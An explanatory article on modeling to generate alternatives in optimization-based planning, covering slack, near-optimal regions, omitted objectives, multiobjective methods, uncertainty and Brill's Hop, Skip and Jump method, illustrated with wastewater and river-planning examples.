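# Modeling to generate alternatives: planning when an optimization model leaves objectives out

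## How planners use optimization models

Modeling to generate alternatives (MGA) uses an optimization model to produce several plans instead of the usual one. An optimization model is a mathematical description of a planning problem from which a computer can work out the best plan. Each MGA plan must do well on the goals in the model, usually cost, and the plans must differ as much as possible in what people would build or do. Planners want several plans because no model contains everything that matters to the choice. Brill, Chang and Hopkins (1982), in *Modeling to Generate Alternatives*, write that some issues are qualitative, some are unknown, and some the decision makers have not revealed. One of several plans with nearly equal costs may therefore be much better than the others on issues outside the model. The technique began in American land-use and water planning around 1980. Its main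 users today plan energy systems. Models of these systems rarely represent political feasibility, social acceptance or local environmental damage in full, according to Hajikazemi and Steinke (2026) in *G-ORACLE*.

*Methods for Generating Alternative Solutions to Water Resources Planning Problems* (Chang, Brill and Hopkins, 1981) describes an example region with 15 sources of wastewater, 12 possible sites for treatment plants, and 15 possible routes for interceptors, the large pipes that carry sewage between places. The cheapest plan costs $1.917 million a year and has six treatment plants and nine interceptors. A second plan costs $2.076 million, about 8% more. It has nine plants and replaces all nine interceptors with seven new ones, one of which follows an old route but carries sewage in the opposite direction. A third plan, at $2.108 million, has 11 plants and only four interceptors. People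 who live beside one of the sites, or a town that would rather treat its own sewage, will care a good deal which plan the region builds, but the model's only objective is annual cost.

### Linear and mixed-integer programs

The simplest kind of optimization model in wide use is the linear program. It has three ingredients. The decision variables are the quantities that the model may choose, such as the amount of sewage that each plant treats. The objective is the number to make as small (or as large) as possible. The constraints are the conditions that any acceptable plan must meet: all the sewage has to go somewhere, and no plant can treat more than its capacity. If x stands for the whole list of decision variables, the program reads:

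minimize c·x subject to Ax ≤ b

Here c lists the cost of one unit of each variable, so c·x = c₁x₁ + c₂x₂ + ... is the total cost. Each row of the table A gives the weights for one constraint, and the matching number in the list b is the limit that the weighted sum of the variables may not exceed. A plan that meets every constraint is feasible, and a feasible plan with the lowest cost is an optimum.

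"Linear" means that the second unit of anything costs the same as the first. Treatment plants do not work like that, because even a tiny one has a large cost just for existing. Chang and colleagues therefore used a mixed-integer program, in which some variables can take only whole values, here 0 or 1. For each site j, the variable Y equals 1 if the region builds a plant there and 0 if it does not, while a second variable, PQ, gives the amount of sewage treated. The plant's cost is then

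FC × Y + PC × PQ

where FC is the fixed charge and PC the cost per unit treated. A further constraint, PQ ≤ M × Y, with M an upper limit on the plant's size, ties the two variables together. If Y is 0 the plant can treat nothing, and if Y is 1 the region owes the full fixed charge however little sewage arrives. The interceptors have the same pair of variables. Altogether the model has 28 continuous variables, 28 zero-one variables and 43 constraints.

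That model is small, but its 28 yes-or-no choices allow about 268 million combinations. Solvers avoid trying them all by using branch and bound. The solver fixes some of the choices and works out the lowest cost that any plan with those choices could have. If it has already found a plan that costs less than that, it discards every plan with those choices.

In a linear program, any blend of two feasible plans is also feasible, so the feasible plans form a single flat-sided block. In a mixed-integer program, they fall into separate pieces because yes-or-no decisions have no values in between. Energy models can be very large, and Hajikazemi and Steinke note that modelers typically keep them linear so that a computer can solve them.

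### Decision space, slack and the near-optimal region

A plan assigns a value to each decision variable. These values serve as coordinates, so each plan is a point in what planners call the decision space, which has one dimension for every decision variable. The sewer model's decision space has 56 dimensions. The closer together two plans are in this space, the more similar their decisions are, whatever the plans cost.

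Slack is the amount by which a plan may be worse than the optimum and still be acceptable, usually as a percentage of the lowest cost. The near-optimal region consists of all the feasible plans within the slack. If ν* is the lowest cost and ε the slack, these are the plans that satisfy

Ax ≤ b and c·x ≤ (1 + ε)ν*

so the slack simply adds one more constraint to the original program. In the sewer case Chang and colleagues set the slack at 10%, a figure they describe as arbitrary, which put the ceiling at $2.108 million. Their third plan uses all of it.

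*An Optimal Solution is Not Enough* (Viens, Skolfield and colleagues, 2025) traces interest in alternative solutions to separate work in infrastructure planning and agricultural economics in the 1970s. It uses an example with two decision variables, x₁ and x₂, to show why a little slack can matter so much. The feasible plans fill a triangle with corners at (1, 100), (99, 100) and (100, 1), and the objective is to make x₁ as large as possible. The only optimum is the corner at (100, 1), where x₂ is at its lowest.

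Now allow a slack of 1%, so that any plan with x₁ of at least 99 is acceptable. The near-optimal region is then a strip on the right-hand side of the triangle, only one unit wide, but x₂ ranges from 1 to 100 within it. Suppose someone wants x₂ to be high, which the objective leaves out. The optimum has the lowest x₂ in the whole triangle. The plan at (99, 100) has the highest, a hundred times as much, for a loss of 1% on the objective.

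If the corner at (99, 100) moves one unit to the right, to (100, 100), every point on the right-hand edge becomes an optimum. A solver will then return one of them more or less arbitrarily, with x₂ anywhere from 1 to 100. An error of one unit in the data would be enough to turn one triangle into the other. The triangle is an extreme, illustrative case, and real near-optimal regions may not be so long and thin. How wide they are in practice is an empirical question. In the sewer example, at least, 10% was enough to go from six treatment plants to 11.

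### Several objectives and the noninferior frontier

If somebody cares about x₂, an obvious response is to add it to the model, as multiobjective methods do. Suppose a river authority wants both low cost and low pollution. A plan is inferior if another feasible plan is at least as good on both objectives and better on one. The plans that are not inferior form the noninferior frontier, also called the Pareto frontier. No feasible plan improves on any of these in one modeled objective without doing worse in another. On a graph of cost against pollution, the frontier is a curve that shows how much each further reduction in pollution costs.

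Analysts trace the curve in two standard ways. In the weighting method, the analyst multiplies each objective by a weight, adds them together, solves the single-objective program, and repeats this with other weights. In the constraint method, the analyst minimizes one objective, such as cost, while holding pollution below a limit, and repeats this with other limits. Each run gives one point on the frontier. Weighting can miss points on nonconvex parts of the frontier, which arise easily in mixed-integer programs, but the constraint method can still find them. The people in charge then choose among the points.

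Public agencies have used models with several objectives. Planners in Du Page County, Illinois, prepared a comprehensive land-use plan using a model that combined five weighted objectives: conflict between neighboring land uses, travel time, tax costs, environmental harm and the cost of community facilities. *Development of a Comprehensive Land Use Plan* (1979) reports that 31 of the county's 32 municipalities accepted the plan, with requests for revision on only 0.5% of the acreage. An optimization model could therefore produce a plan that local governments would accept, at least when it included several of the objectives people cared about.

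A multiobjective method needs every objective in mathematical form, but Chang and colleagues point out that some are hard to quantify. With many more than two objectives, computing the whole frontier may also be impractical, and many of the plans along it hardly differ. In 1976 the operations researcher Ralph Steuer proposed a filter to pick out dissimilar plans, but it measured dissimilarity by the plans' scores on the objectives. Two plans can have almost the same cost and pollution but put the treatment plants in different towns, and a graph of the objectives would show them as practically one point. In *The Use of Optimization Models in Public-Sector Planning*, Brill (1979) raised the deeper objection that the best plan may not be on the frontier at all if the model omits an objective.

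### Sensitivity analysis

Planners also routinely questioned an optimum through sensitivity analysis, which involves changing the numbers in the model and seeing how the answer changes. MIT OpenCourseWare's lecture notes *Sensitivity Analysis* list the usual questions for a linear program: how the lowest cost responds to changes in the costs c, the limits b or the coefficients A, and what adding a variable or constraint would do. The answers are useful, particularly when a price or population forecast is in doubt. The procedure does produce other plans, but they are usually similar to the first.

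When a linear program of this kind has an optimum, it has one at a corner of the feasible block. A small change in the costs leaves the corners in place and only tilts the direction in which plans get cheaper, so the plan stays the same until the change passes some threshold. The optimum then moves to a neighboring corner, where typically one quantity has risen from zero, another has fallen to zero, and the rest have adjusted. A small change in the limits b shifts the sides of the block and the corner slightly, which typically means the same plants at slightly different sizes. Brill, Flach and colleagues (1990), in *MGA*, accordingly warn that sensitivity analysis may leave the decision maker with a "homogeneous set of alternatives".

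Asking for the second-best plan, then the third-best, and so on has the same weakness. *Generating Alternative Solutions for Dynamic Programming Models of Water Resources Problems* (Hopkins, Brill and Wong, 1981) discusses a method of this kind that Richard Bellman and Robert Kalaba published in 1960. Bellman and Kalaba suggested that a runner-up in the model might be the better solution to the real problem, but each new plan from their method may differ from the earlier ones in only one decision. A planner choosing a route through a network would get the best path with one detour, then the best path with another.

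This doesn't always hold, though. Hopkins and colleagues concede that blocking one link can sometimes change an entire path. In the triangle above, the corners at (100, 1) and (99, 100) are neighbors, and adding x₂ to the objective with a weight of just over 1/99 would move the optimum from the first to the second. An analyst could find the second plan this way, but would have no particular reason to try without already suspecting that x₂ mattered.

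### Planning practice in the 1970s

Engineers had these tools when they began to offer optimization models to the public bodies that laid out sewers, allocated land and managed floodplains. Liebman (1976) wrote in *Some Simple-Minded Observations on the Role of Optimization in Public Systems Decision-Making* that formal optimization was not widely accepted for solving public problems because they are often ill-defined, with fuzzy constraints and several vague objectives.

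In the conventional process, agencies usually compared only a few alternatives because they lacked the staff, computing and time to draw up more. Chang and colleagues cite a 1973 review by Hahn and others that found this in regional wastewater planning and urged planners to examine as many meaningful alternatives as they could. Computer models could help, and an early attempt by the Southeastern Wisconsin Regional Planning Commission used a random search to generate land-use plans. But analysts mostly solved their models for the single best plan and then varied the numbers.

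Practitioners had a motto from a 1962 textbook by the mathematician Richard Hamming, "the purpose of computing is insight, not numbers". Geoffrion (1976) applied it to optimization in *The Purpose of Mathematical Programming is Insight, Not Numbers*. Geoffrion complained that a solver gives a solution but no explanation of why it is best, and a manager who cannot see why has little reason to trust it.

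The paper's example is a manufacturer with one factory in California, about 130 customer zones across the United States and about 65 possible warehouse sites. An integer program with more than 1,400 zero-one variables gave a solution with 24 warehouses. To find out why, Geoffrion built a model simple enough to solve with a formula, in which demand is spread evenly over the map and all warehouses are alike. Only two costs then depend on the number of warehouses. Fixed costs rise with each one added, and the cost of delivery to customers falls as the warehouses get closer to them. The formula gave a best number of about 41, far above the program's 24, while a second simple model that included the cost of shipping goods from the factory gave 26. But the first model predicted changes well. When delivery rates rose by 13%, the formula implied an increase from 26 warehouses to 28.2, and the full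 program gave 28.

In the same simple model, cost hardly varied near its minimum. Any number of warehouses from about 33 to 51 kept the two costs within 1% of the lowest possible. A company that preferred fewer or more warehouses for other reasons could have had them at little extra cost.

Geoffrion used this to explain an optimum and did not propose giving the manager several plans. Chang and colleagues quote both Hamming and Geoffrion and extend the motto, arguing that if a model is meant to give insight and help the person who decides, it can be used to generate alternatives for that person to evaluate. Hopkins and colleagues argue for alternatives because people know things they cannot write into a model, and to use that knowledge they have to see plans that differ in ways they can recognize.

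## Objectives a model leaves out, and why its optimum may be the wrong plan

By the late 1970s, analysts who found least-cost models too narrow could add objectives such as pollution. Brill thought this did not go far enough. In *The Use of Optimization Models in Public-Sector Planning*, Brill traced both least-cost and multiobjective models to an "optimistic philosophy", the belief that an analyst can use a model to obtain "the answer". Brill gave two reasons to doubt this belief. First, when a model omits an objective, the best plan can lie off the model's noninferior frontier. Second, people's preferences can be so irregular that many different plans each look better than any similar plan.

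### Good plans that are inferior in the model

Suppose a river authority has a model with two objectives, cost and pollution. Plan P costs $100 million and leaves 10 units of pollution in the river. Plan Q costs $104 million and leaves 11. Q is worse on both, so it is inferior, and neither standard multiobjective method will produce it. In the weighting method, P's total of 100w₁ + 10w₂ is below Q's total of 104w₁ + 11w₂ for any positive weights. In the constraint method, any limit on pollution that allows Q also allows P, which is cheaper.

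Suppose that P requires the authority to demolish 60 homes and Q only five. With homes as a third objective, neither plan is inferior to the other, and the choice depends on what people value. If the authority would pay $2 million to avoid one unit of pollution, Q is $6 million worse than P on the two modeled objectives. But Q spares 55 more homes, so it is the better plan if sparing a home is worth more than about $109,000 beyond the purchase price, which the model already includes in the cost.

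The same thing can happen whenever a model leaves out an objective. When an analyst adds another objective, plans that were inferior can join the noninferior frontier. A plan already on the frontier stays there unless another plan ties with it on the original objectives and does better on the new one.

In *公共部門計画問題への多目的数理計画手法の適用と問題点*, a Japanese survey of multiobjective methods in public planning, Nakamura (中村, 1988) uses three plans to show how a model that leaves out objectives can select the wrong plan. Plan A is best on one objective. When a second objective also matters, people prefer plan B, which was not optimal on the first alone. When a third matters too, they may prefer plan C, which is inferior on the first two. Nakamura adds that most plans on the frontier for the full set of objectives are not on the frontier for an incomplete set.

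The best plan can be inferior in the model, but many inferior plans really are bad. One that cost $104 million, left 11 units of pollution and destroyed 60 homes would have no advantages. Planners therefore need to limit how far from the frontier they look, and they can use slack to do so. Chang and colleagues note that an analyst can set a separate target for each modeled objective. Q qualifies if the authority accepts 4% more cost and 10% more pollution than P, but a cost slack of 3% would exclude it.

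### Qualitative, unknown and unrevealed objectives

In *Modeling to Generate Alternatives*, Brill, Chang and Hopkins list omitted issues that are qualitative, unknown or unrevealed. People can talk about a qualitative issue but have trouble putting a number on it. One example is opposition to wind turbines because of how they change a landscape. *Near-optimal energy planning strategies with modeling to generate alternatives* (Lombardi, van Greevenbroek and colleagues, 2025) includes this opposition among the things a cost-optimal plan may overlook.

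Official guidance does not necessarily solve the problem. The US Water Resources Council told planners to evaluate projects on national economic development, environmental quality, regional development and social well-being. Nakamura points out that an analyst cannot maximize a goal such as social well-being until someone has replaced it with things to measure. Those may then need dividing again. Cleaner river water, for instance, might mean connecting more homes to sewers and getting factories to reuse more water. People can disagree with each substitution.

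An objective is unknown if nobody has thought of it when the analyst builds the model. *Computing Necessary Conditions for Near-Optimality in Capacity Expansion Planning Problems* (2021) attributes such gaps to lack of knowledge or unconscious bias. According to Lombardi and colleagues, cost-optimal energy plans tend to crowd wind farms into a few of the windiest places or include power lines that carry little electricity. A modeler may not think to forbid either until a plan contains it. The homes in the example above are easy to count, but they too could be an unknown objective if nobody thought of counting them.

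Unrevealed objectives are those that the people in charge know but keep private. A council leader might want to keep a sewage plant out of a district that will decide the next election, but probably wouldn't tell the analyst. If the analyst presents several plans, the leader can choose one without giving that reason. This makes MGA more useful to the leader, but not necessarily to the public. Nakamura reports that Cohon and Marks, who reviewed multiobjective methods in 1975, valued making trade-offs explicit, partly because doing so could prevent decisions against the public interest.

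### Many local optima

Brill's other argument applies even to a model that includes every objective. It concerns the "wavy indifference functions" mentioned in the abstract of *The Use of Optimization Models in Public-Sector Planning*. On a graph of cost against pollution, an indifference curve joins outcomes that people consider equally good. If these curves are smooth and bend only one way, an analyst can often find the best point by moving along the frontier as long as each step improves the plan. If they are wavy, the analyst may stop at a local optimum, a plan that is better than its neighbors but not the best overall.

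Suppose a town values each unit of pollution removed at $2 million, and would value reopening its beach at another $30 million. The beach can reopen only when pollution falls to 4 units. Four plans lie on the frontier:

| Cost ($ million) | Pollution (units) | Net gain over the cheapest plan ($ million) |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 100 | 10 | 0 |
| 106 | 8 | −2 |
| 114 | 6 | −6 |
| 124 | 4 | +18 |

If an analyst starts with the cheapest of the four plans and asks whether the town would pay for a little less pollution, the town will say no. It likes the third plan even less than the second, but it prefers the fourth to all the others. Nakamura expects public bodies to have complicated preferences like this because they act for groups of people, and because new information and political judgments change what they want.

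This argument favors showing people plans that are far apart over methods that infer what they want from a few small trade-offs. It does not by itself justify searching among inferior plans, because looking at the whole frontier would also reveal the fourth plan.

### Five premises

In *Modeling to Generate Alternatives*, Brill, Chang and Hopkins put more weight on near-ties between plans with drastically different decisions. The case for generating a small number of such plans needs five premises:

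1. Models omit things that matter to the choice.
2. Many very different plans are nearly tied on what the model includes.
3. Plans that differ in their decisions also differ on what the model omits.
4. People recognize a better plan when they see it.
5. A few plans are enough.

Most planners would agree that models omit objectives. Whether other plans score nearly as well as the optimum depends on the problem, but an analyst can check by allowing some slack in the objective and solving again. It is much harder to check whether different decisions lead to different results on the omitted objectives, because the model doesn't measure those results. Moving a treatment plant across a valley changes several decision variables, but it doesn't help residents if the new site has as many homes beside it as the old one. Moving one pipe by 50 meters might save a cemetery even though it hardly changes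 the model's variables.

People can recognize a better plan most easily when they already have a preference that they have not disclosed. If nobody has thought of an objective, something about the plan has to bring it to mind, and a table of plant capacities may not. Experiments can test how reliably people spot better plans.

The number of plans needed depends on how often a different plan is also better. Suppose each alternative has a one-in-five chance of being better than the optimum when all objectives are counted, independently of the others. The chance that at least one of four alternatives is better is 1 − 0.8⁴, or 59%. If each has only a one-in-50 chance, four alternatives give 8%, and the planner would need 35 for even odds. These figures are only a rough illustration, because plans designed to differ are not independent draws, but they show how much the link between decisions and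 omitted objectives affects whether a few alternatives are enough.

Setting the slack also means assuming a maximum acceptable cost. Bergup, Finke and colleagues (2026) explain in *Value-focused modelling to generate alternatives* that MGA treats this maximum and the technical requirements as the boundaries of the real decision. If people would pay more than the maximum for something they care about, the best plan lies outside the region the analyst searches.

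### Adding the missing objective

Once someone has noticed the homes, the analyst can count them and add a third objective. The analyst can also ask people what else they care about and add that to the model. For objectives that people can name and measure, this is usually better than MGA. The solver can search directly for the plan that destroys the fewest homes at an acceptable cost, while an MGA run that doesn't account for homes will find that plan only by luck. Lombardi and colleagues, who advocate MGA, concede that multiobjective optimization is effective when the goals are few and clearly defined.

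Asking stakeholders can uncover many of their objectives. Bergup and colleagues worked with 11 stakeholders on a carbon-free energy supply for Ruhr University Bochum, a German campus that uses about as much energy as 12,000 households. The researchers drew up objectives from structured interviews, used them to guide an MGA algorithm that generated 691 plans, and then evaluated the plans by the stakeholders' preferences. They criticize ordinary MGA because its plans may match stakeholders' interests only incidentally. But they also wanted a large set of alternatives, because ranking can only identify the best of the plans already generated.

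Defenders of MGA reply first that some objectives are hard to measure. Nakamura describes the difficulty in sewage planning, where the choice of sites affects land purchases, the quality of the receiving water, who runs the plants, the order in which crews lay the pipes, and who pays. Modeling all this realistically makes the problem hard to solve and produces trade-offs too tangled to help anyone decide, while a simple model is unrealistic. Turning an objective into a constraint creates a different problem, because constraints are strict and, as Lombardi and colleagues note, real limits are typically blurry. For example, a limit of ten demolitions puts no penalty on the tenth but rules out any plan with an eleventh.

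Another reply is that some objectives emerge only when people see plans, so interviews held beforehand cannot uncover them. In 1973 the planning theorists Horst Rittel and Melvin Webber called public planning problems "wicked", partly because nobody can state them definitively in advance. Nakamura summarizes their point as the problem becoming clear only once there is an answer.

A planner could also deal with missing objectives without MGA, by showing people the optimum, listening to their complaints, changing the model and solving it again. Bergup and colleagues cite a 2018 study by McKenna and others that refined its alternatives in much this way, through discussions with stakeholders, but they object that such ad hoc changes are hard to reproduce and probably leave much of the decision space unexplored. Their point about coverage is fair, but a town that needs one acceptable plan may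 not care whether another analyst could reproduce the discussion.

Finally, Lombardi and colleagues consider multiobjective optimization poorly suited to more than two or three objectives. With ten limits for each additional objective, the constraint method takes ten runs for two objectives, 100 for three and 100,000 for six. The frontier also rules out fewer plans as objectives are added. If plans' scores on different objectives are independent, the chance that a given plan beats another on all k objectives is 1/2ᵏ, which is one in four for two objectives but about one in 1,000 for ten. With ten objectives, almost every plan is therefore noninferior.

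But MGA has a similar difficulty, because a decision space usually has far more dimensions than there are objectives. The sewer model's decision space had 56 dimensions, too many for a handful of plans to cover. Having many objectives is therefore a weaker reason to use MGA than having objectives that nobody can state beforehand.

Planners can use both methods. Brill, Chang and Hopkins first illustrated their method on a land-use model that already had several objectives. *Multi-objective near-optimal necessary conditions for multi-sectoral planning* (2023) likewise recommends looking at near-optimal plans because they may cost more but do better on unmodeled objectives such as risk or social acceptance. It makes sense to put the objectives people can name and measure into the model, and to generate alternatives to help account for the rest.

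### Parametric and structural uncertainty

Structural uncertainty is doubt about the form of a model, including which objectives it contains. It differs from parametric uncertainty, which is doubt about the numbers put into the model, such as the future price of gas. In the river example, the authority faces parametric uncertainty if Q might cost $99 million instead of $104 million, and structural uncertainty if the model leaves out homes. *The use of multiple models within an organisation* (2020) states that, because of structural uncertainty, good outcomes in the model do not ensure good outcomes in the real world.

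Besides sensitivity analysis, analysts have several methods for dealing with parametric uncertainty. Monte Carlo analysis draws many sets of inputs at random and solves the model for each. Stochastic programming puts several possible futures into one model. *Exploring Low-Regret Energy System Transition Pathways with Modeling to Generate Alternatives* (Schricker, Schmitt and colleagues, 2026) uses a two-stage version, in which the planner must choose the same investments for every future but can operate the equipment differently in each.

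The planner also needs a rule for comparing plans across futures. One rule is to minimize expected cost, which requires a probability for each future. Another is minimax regret, which selects the plan whose largest regret is smallest. A plan's regret in a given future is how much more it costs than the cheapest plan for that future. For an industrial energy system in Germany, Schricker and colleagues found a plan that cost at most 2.2% more than the cheapest plan in each of their scenarios. Plans optimized for a single scenario cost up to 30.9% more than the cheapest plan when a different scenario occurred.

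The river authority would not learn about the homes from any of these methods. DeCarolis (2011) observed in *Using modeling to generate alternatives (MGA) to expand our thinking* that many modelers respond to structural uncertainty by building larger and more complex models. Elder, Moreno-Cruz and colleagues (2026) argue in *Energy systems models are diagnostic tools, not projection machines* that complexity does not resolve uncertainty. Each addition brings more inputs to estimate and makes the results harder to explore and interpret. With 250 independent, normally distributed inputs, the chance that at least one turns out more than three standard deviations from its mean is about one in two. To add homes to the model, the authority would likewise have to estimate how many will stand on each site when building starts and decide how much weight to give each one.

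MGA changes the model's objective, not its inputs. *A New Generation of Energy-Economy Modeling at the U.S. Energy Information Administration* (2025) therefore suggests it for structural uncertainty in the linear parts of the agency's new model. In *Energy Scenario Exploration with Modeling to Generate Alternatives (MGA)*, DeCarolis, Babaee and colleagues (2016) say that sensitivity analysis and Monte Carlo simulation may find different plans but do not account for structural uncertainty. They add that MGA's plans can equally well be read as the result of changes in the cost coefficients.

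The mathematics of linear programs explains how both can be true. An MGA run minimizes a new sum p·x, such as the total capacity of the plants that earlier plans used, while keeping the cost c·x within the slack. Duality theory guarantees a number μ, zero or positive, such that the resulting plan also minimizes p·x + μ(c·x) over all feasible plans, with no limit on cost. If μ is positive, dividing by it gives

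(c + p/μ)·x

which is the original objective with different unit costs. The MGA plan is therefore an optimum of the original model at those costs, though perhaps one of several. With yes-or-no decisions, this equivalence can fail.

In a linear model, then, an analyst could find the same plans by trying enough changes in cost. But analysts normally vary costs only within the range they consider plausible. The authority's model would rank Q above P if it priced pollution at $2 million a unit and added a surcharge of more than $109,000 for each demolished home. An analyst would try that surcharge only after thinking of the homes, not because of doubts about construction prices, whereas MGA can produce a plan like Q before anyone has thought of the homes.

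MGA deals with only part of structural uncertainty, because every alternative must still satisfy the model's constraints. If the equations overstate how much sewage a plant can treat, the error applies to every plan. Wrong prices can also make an expensive plan look nearly optimal. To address this, Schricker and colleagues combine the two kinds of method, accepting an alternative only if its cost stays within a chosen percentage of the lowest cost in every scenario.

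## Making plans different: the Hop, Skip and Jump method and its first trials

A solver minimizes or maximizes a number, so an analyst who wants a different plan has to express difference as a number. In 1979 Brill proposed a simple way to do this, the Hop, Skip and Jump method (HSJ), which penalizes a new plan for using whatever earlier plans used. Brill and colleagues at the University of Illinois then tested HSJ and several rival methods on sewer, land use and floodplain problems. The problems were small, but the results show how much the alternatives depend on the definition of difference.

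### The HSJ algorithm

For a linear program, Chang and colleagues describe a procedure that amounts to four steps:

1. Solve the original model to find the cheapest plan and the lowest cost, ν*.
2. Choose a slack ε and add the constraint that a plan may cost no more than (1 + ε)ν*.
3. List every decision variable that is above zero in any plan found so far. Drop the cost objective and minimize the sum of the listed variables instead.
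4. Add the new plan to the set and return to step 3. Stop when a run gives nothing new or when every variable is on the list.

If K is the list in step 3, each run after the first solves

minimize Σ xₖ (for k in K) subject to Ax ≤ b and c·x ≤ (1 + ε)ν*

All the original constraints remain, so every new plan is feasible, and a solver that could handle the original model can usually handle the new one. Several plans may tie for the smallest sum, so Chang and colleagues add the cost to the new objective, multiplied by a factor so small that it only breaks ties. Later algorithms mostly replace the sum in step 3 with something else.

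Suppose a town has ten units of sewage to treat and three possible sites, each big enough for all ten. A unit costs 10 at site A, 10.2 at B and 10.4 at C. The cheapest plan treats everything at A and costs 100. HSJ then gives these plans:

| Run | Sum to minimize | Plan with 5% slack | Cost | Plan with 1% slack | Cost |
|---:|---|---|---:|---|---:|
| 1 | Cost | 10 at A | 100 | 10 at A | 100 |
| 2 | A | 10 at B | 102 | 5 at A, 5 at B | 101 |
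| 3 | A + B | 10 at C | 104 | 7.5 at A, 2.5 at C | 101 |

With 5% slack, the second run can empty site A by using B, C or both. The small cost term makes it choose B because it is cheaper. The third run penalizes A and B, so everything goes to C. With 1% slack, the town can spend only one unit of money more than the minimum. Moving a unit of sewage from A adds 0.2 to the cost if it goes to B and 0.4 if it goes to C, so at most five units can move to B, or 2.5 to C. After three runs, every site has appeared in some plan, and the procedure stops.

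HSJ can miss good alternatives because it penalizes a site that received one unit exactly as much as a site that received nine. Suppose A in this example can hold only nine units. The cheapest plan then puts nine at A and one at B, for 100.2. The next run penalizes both sites and sends all ten units to C. HSJ now stops, because every site is on the list. It never proposes treating everything at B, although that plan costs only 102 and is very different from the other two. Chang and colleagues suggest listing only the variables that had large values in earlier plans, or giving the variables different weights.

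A linear objective can't directly maximize the distance from earlier plans. If a variable was 5 in an earlier plan, a new plan can differ by raising or lowering it, but a linear objective can push it in only one direction. HSJ avoids this problem by always pushing the used variables down, though the sum it minimizes is only a proxy for difference.

### Three plans for the sewers

In the wastewater problem with 15 sources and 12 possible plant sites, Chang and colleagues had to decide which variables to put in the sum. The model contains both amounts of sewage and yes-or-no choices, and there is no obvious way to weigh a cubic foot per second of sewage against a plant. They began with the amounts alone. With 10% slack, HSJ produced the three plans whose costs appeared earlier. The constraints require plants at sites 2, 5, 11 and 14 in every plan, so the table lists only the others.

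| Annual cost ($ million) | Other plants | Interceptors, grouped by where they lead |
|---:|---|---|
| 1.917 | 8, 15 | 1 and 3 to 2; 4 and 6 to 5; 7 and 9 to 8; 10 to 11; 12 and 13 to 14 |
| 2.076 | 1, 3, 9, 10, 13 | 7 to 1; 4 to 3; 8 and 12 to 9; 9 to 10; 6 and 15 to 11 |
| 2.108 | 1, 3, 8, 9, 10, 12, 15 | 7 to 1; 4 to 3; 6 to 5; 13 to 14 |

In the run that gave the nine-plant plan, HSJ could close only two of the original six plants, 8 and 15, and it closed both. The other four were compulsory, but HSJ could shrink them. New plants at 1 and 3 took over sewage from 2 and 5, and new plants at 9, 10 and 13 took over sewage from 8, 11, 14 and 15.

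The 11-plant plan has a simple explanation. Whatever the plan, the plants have to treat all 79.5 cubic feet per second (cfs) of sewage in the region, so their total never changes. By the third run, the earlier plans had used every interceptor and every plant except the one at site 12. The sum to minimize was therefore

79.5 + (total flow in the interceptors) − (flow treated at site 12)

HSJ could reduce this only by sending less sewage through pipes or by treating more at site 12. It did so by putting plants at almost every candidate site. Sources 4, 6 and 7 are not candidate sites, so they always need a pipe, and the only other interceptor left runs from 13 to 14. With 20% slack, HSJ replaced that interceptor with a plant too, using all 12 candidate sites at a cost of $2.125 million.

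The search for different plans had thus become a search for decentralized ones, only because of how the variables add up. This may still be useful, since Chang and colleagues point out that decentralized plans could have advantages for water quality or for recycling water later. They also expect the effect to be weaker in larger problems, where the first few plans would use only a small share of the possible interceptors.

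When they minimized the number of facilities instead of the amounts of sewage, the first two plans stayed the same, but the third was almost a copy of the cheapest. The only difference was that it treated the sewage from source 12 on site instead of piping it to 14. This happened because every source needs either a plant or a pipe leading away, so every plan has at least 15 facilities. By the third run, only the plant at 12 was free of penalty, so any plan had to include at least 14 penalized facilities. The 11-plant plan has exactly 14, but so does the near-copy, which is much cheaper.

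Penalizing only the plants also produced a third plan that was close to the cheapest. Chang and colleagues then tried the reverse of HSJ, maximizing the variables that earlier plans had not used, but this rewarded waste. One plan sent 7.9 cfs from source 8 to source 9 and 1.0 cfs back. Another included the fixed charge for an interceptor that carried nothing.

### Measuring the difference between plans

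HSJ's sum guides the search, but the analyst needs a separate measure to judge the results. Chang and colleagues considered simply counting the variables that are above zero in one plan and not in the other. This ignores size: if a variable is 5 in one plan and 1,000 in another, the count treats them as the same. They preferred to add up the absolute differences between the two plans' variables, which they call the metropolitan distance:

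|x₁ − y₁| + |x₂ − y₂| + ...

The metropolitan distance is named after travel on a street grid, where a journey's length is the distance east or west plus the distance north or south. The Euclidean distance is the straight-line distance. Suppose a plan with two decision variables lies at (0, 10). An alternative at (0, 0) changes one variable by 10, and an alternative at (5, 5) changes both by 5. The metropolitan distance to each is 10, but the Euclidean distance is 10 to the first and 7.07 to the second, because it gives more weight to a large change in one variable. Someone who cares mainly about whether a plant closes may prefer that weighting. Chang and colleagues tried both distances on a small land-use problem, found similar patterns, and chose the metropolitan one arbitrarily.

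They measured how different each new plan was by its distance from the nearest earlier one. This matters because plans can all be far from the optimum and still be close to one another. Church and Huber's 1979 method for choosing facility sites measured difference only from the optimum, so it could produce plans that were nearly alike.

By the metropolitan measure, the nine-plant sewer plan differs from the cheapest plan by 157 cfs. The difference can be about twice the total amount of sewage because moving one unit from one plant to another typically changes four variables: the flows at both plants and in two pipes. Only 52.4 cfs can move, since the compulsory plants must treat at least the sewage that originates at their own sites. If each source's sewage passes through only one interceptor, the largest possible difference is 4 × 52.4, or 209.6 cfs, so HSJ achieved three-quarters of the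 maximum. By a count of plants and interceptors, it achieved 23 of 24 possible changes. The 11-plant plan is less novel, differing from the nine-plant plan by 74 cfs and 11 changes.

None of these numbers reflects geography. Whether the region moves a plant to the next field or to the far end of the valley, one variable falls to zero and another rises. Hopkins and colleagues suggest that an analyst could measure the area between two routes on a map, partly because people tend to compare plans by looking at them.

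They also ask whether differences in decisions are always the ones that matter. In a reservoir model, the decisions are how much water to release, and the results include the flow downstream. One plan might keep the flow low all year and another might keep it high. Every decision could differ, but the two flows would be equally steady. Someone who cares about a steady flow would learn little from comparing these plans, and would need to see plans whose flows vary by different amounts. Hopkins and colleagues note that formal models often leave out stability and fairness, both of which depend on this kind of variation. Choosing how to measure difference therefore involves guessing what the model has left out.

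### How slack changed the plans

Chang and colleagues also ran HSJ on the sewers with 5% slack, which capped the cost at $2.013 million. The method found four distinct plans before the fifth run repeated the fourth. The plans had six, eight, eight and nine plants, so the drift toward decentralization was weaker than with 10% slack. The second plan was 118 cfs from the cheapest, compared with 157 cfs at 10%, and the next two were each 66 cfs from their nearest predecessor.

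The tighter ceiling thus gave more plans, but they differed less. Each run could bring in only a few new facilities, so it took more runs to use them all. Raising the ceiling from 10% to 20% made little difference. The nine-plant plan stayed the same, and the third plan, with all 12 plants, was slightly closer to the plan before it than the 11-plant plan had been. That should not happen if HSJ maximized the measured distance, and Chang and colleagues acknowledge the slight inconsistency.

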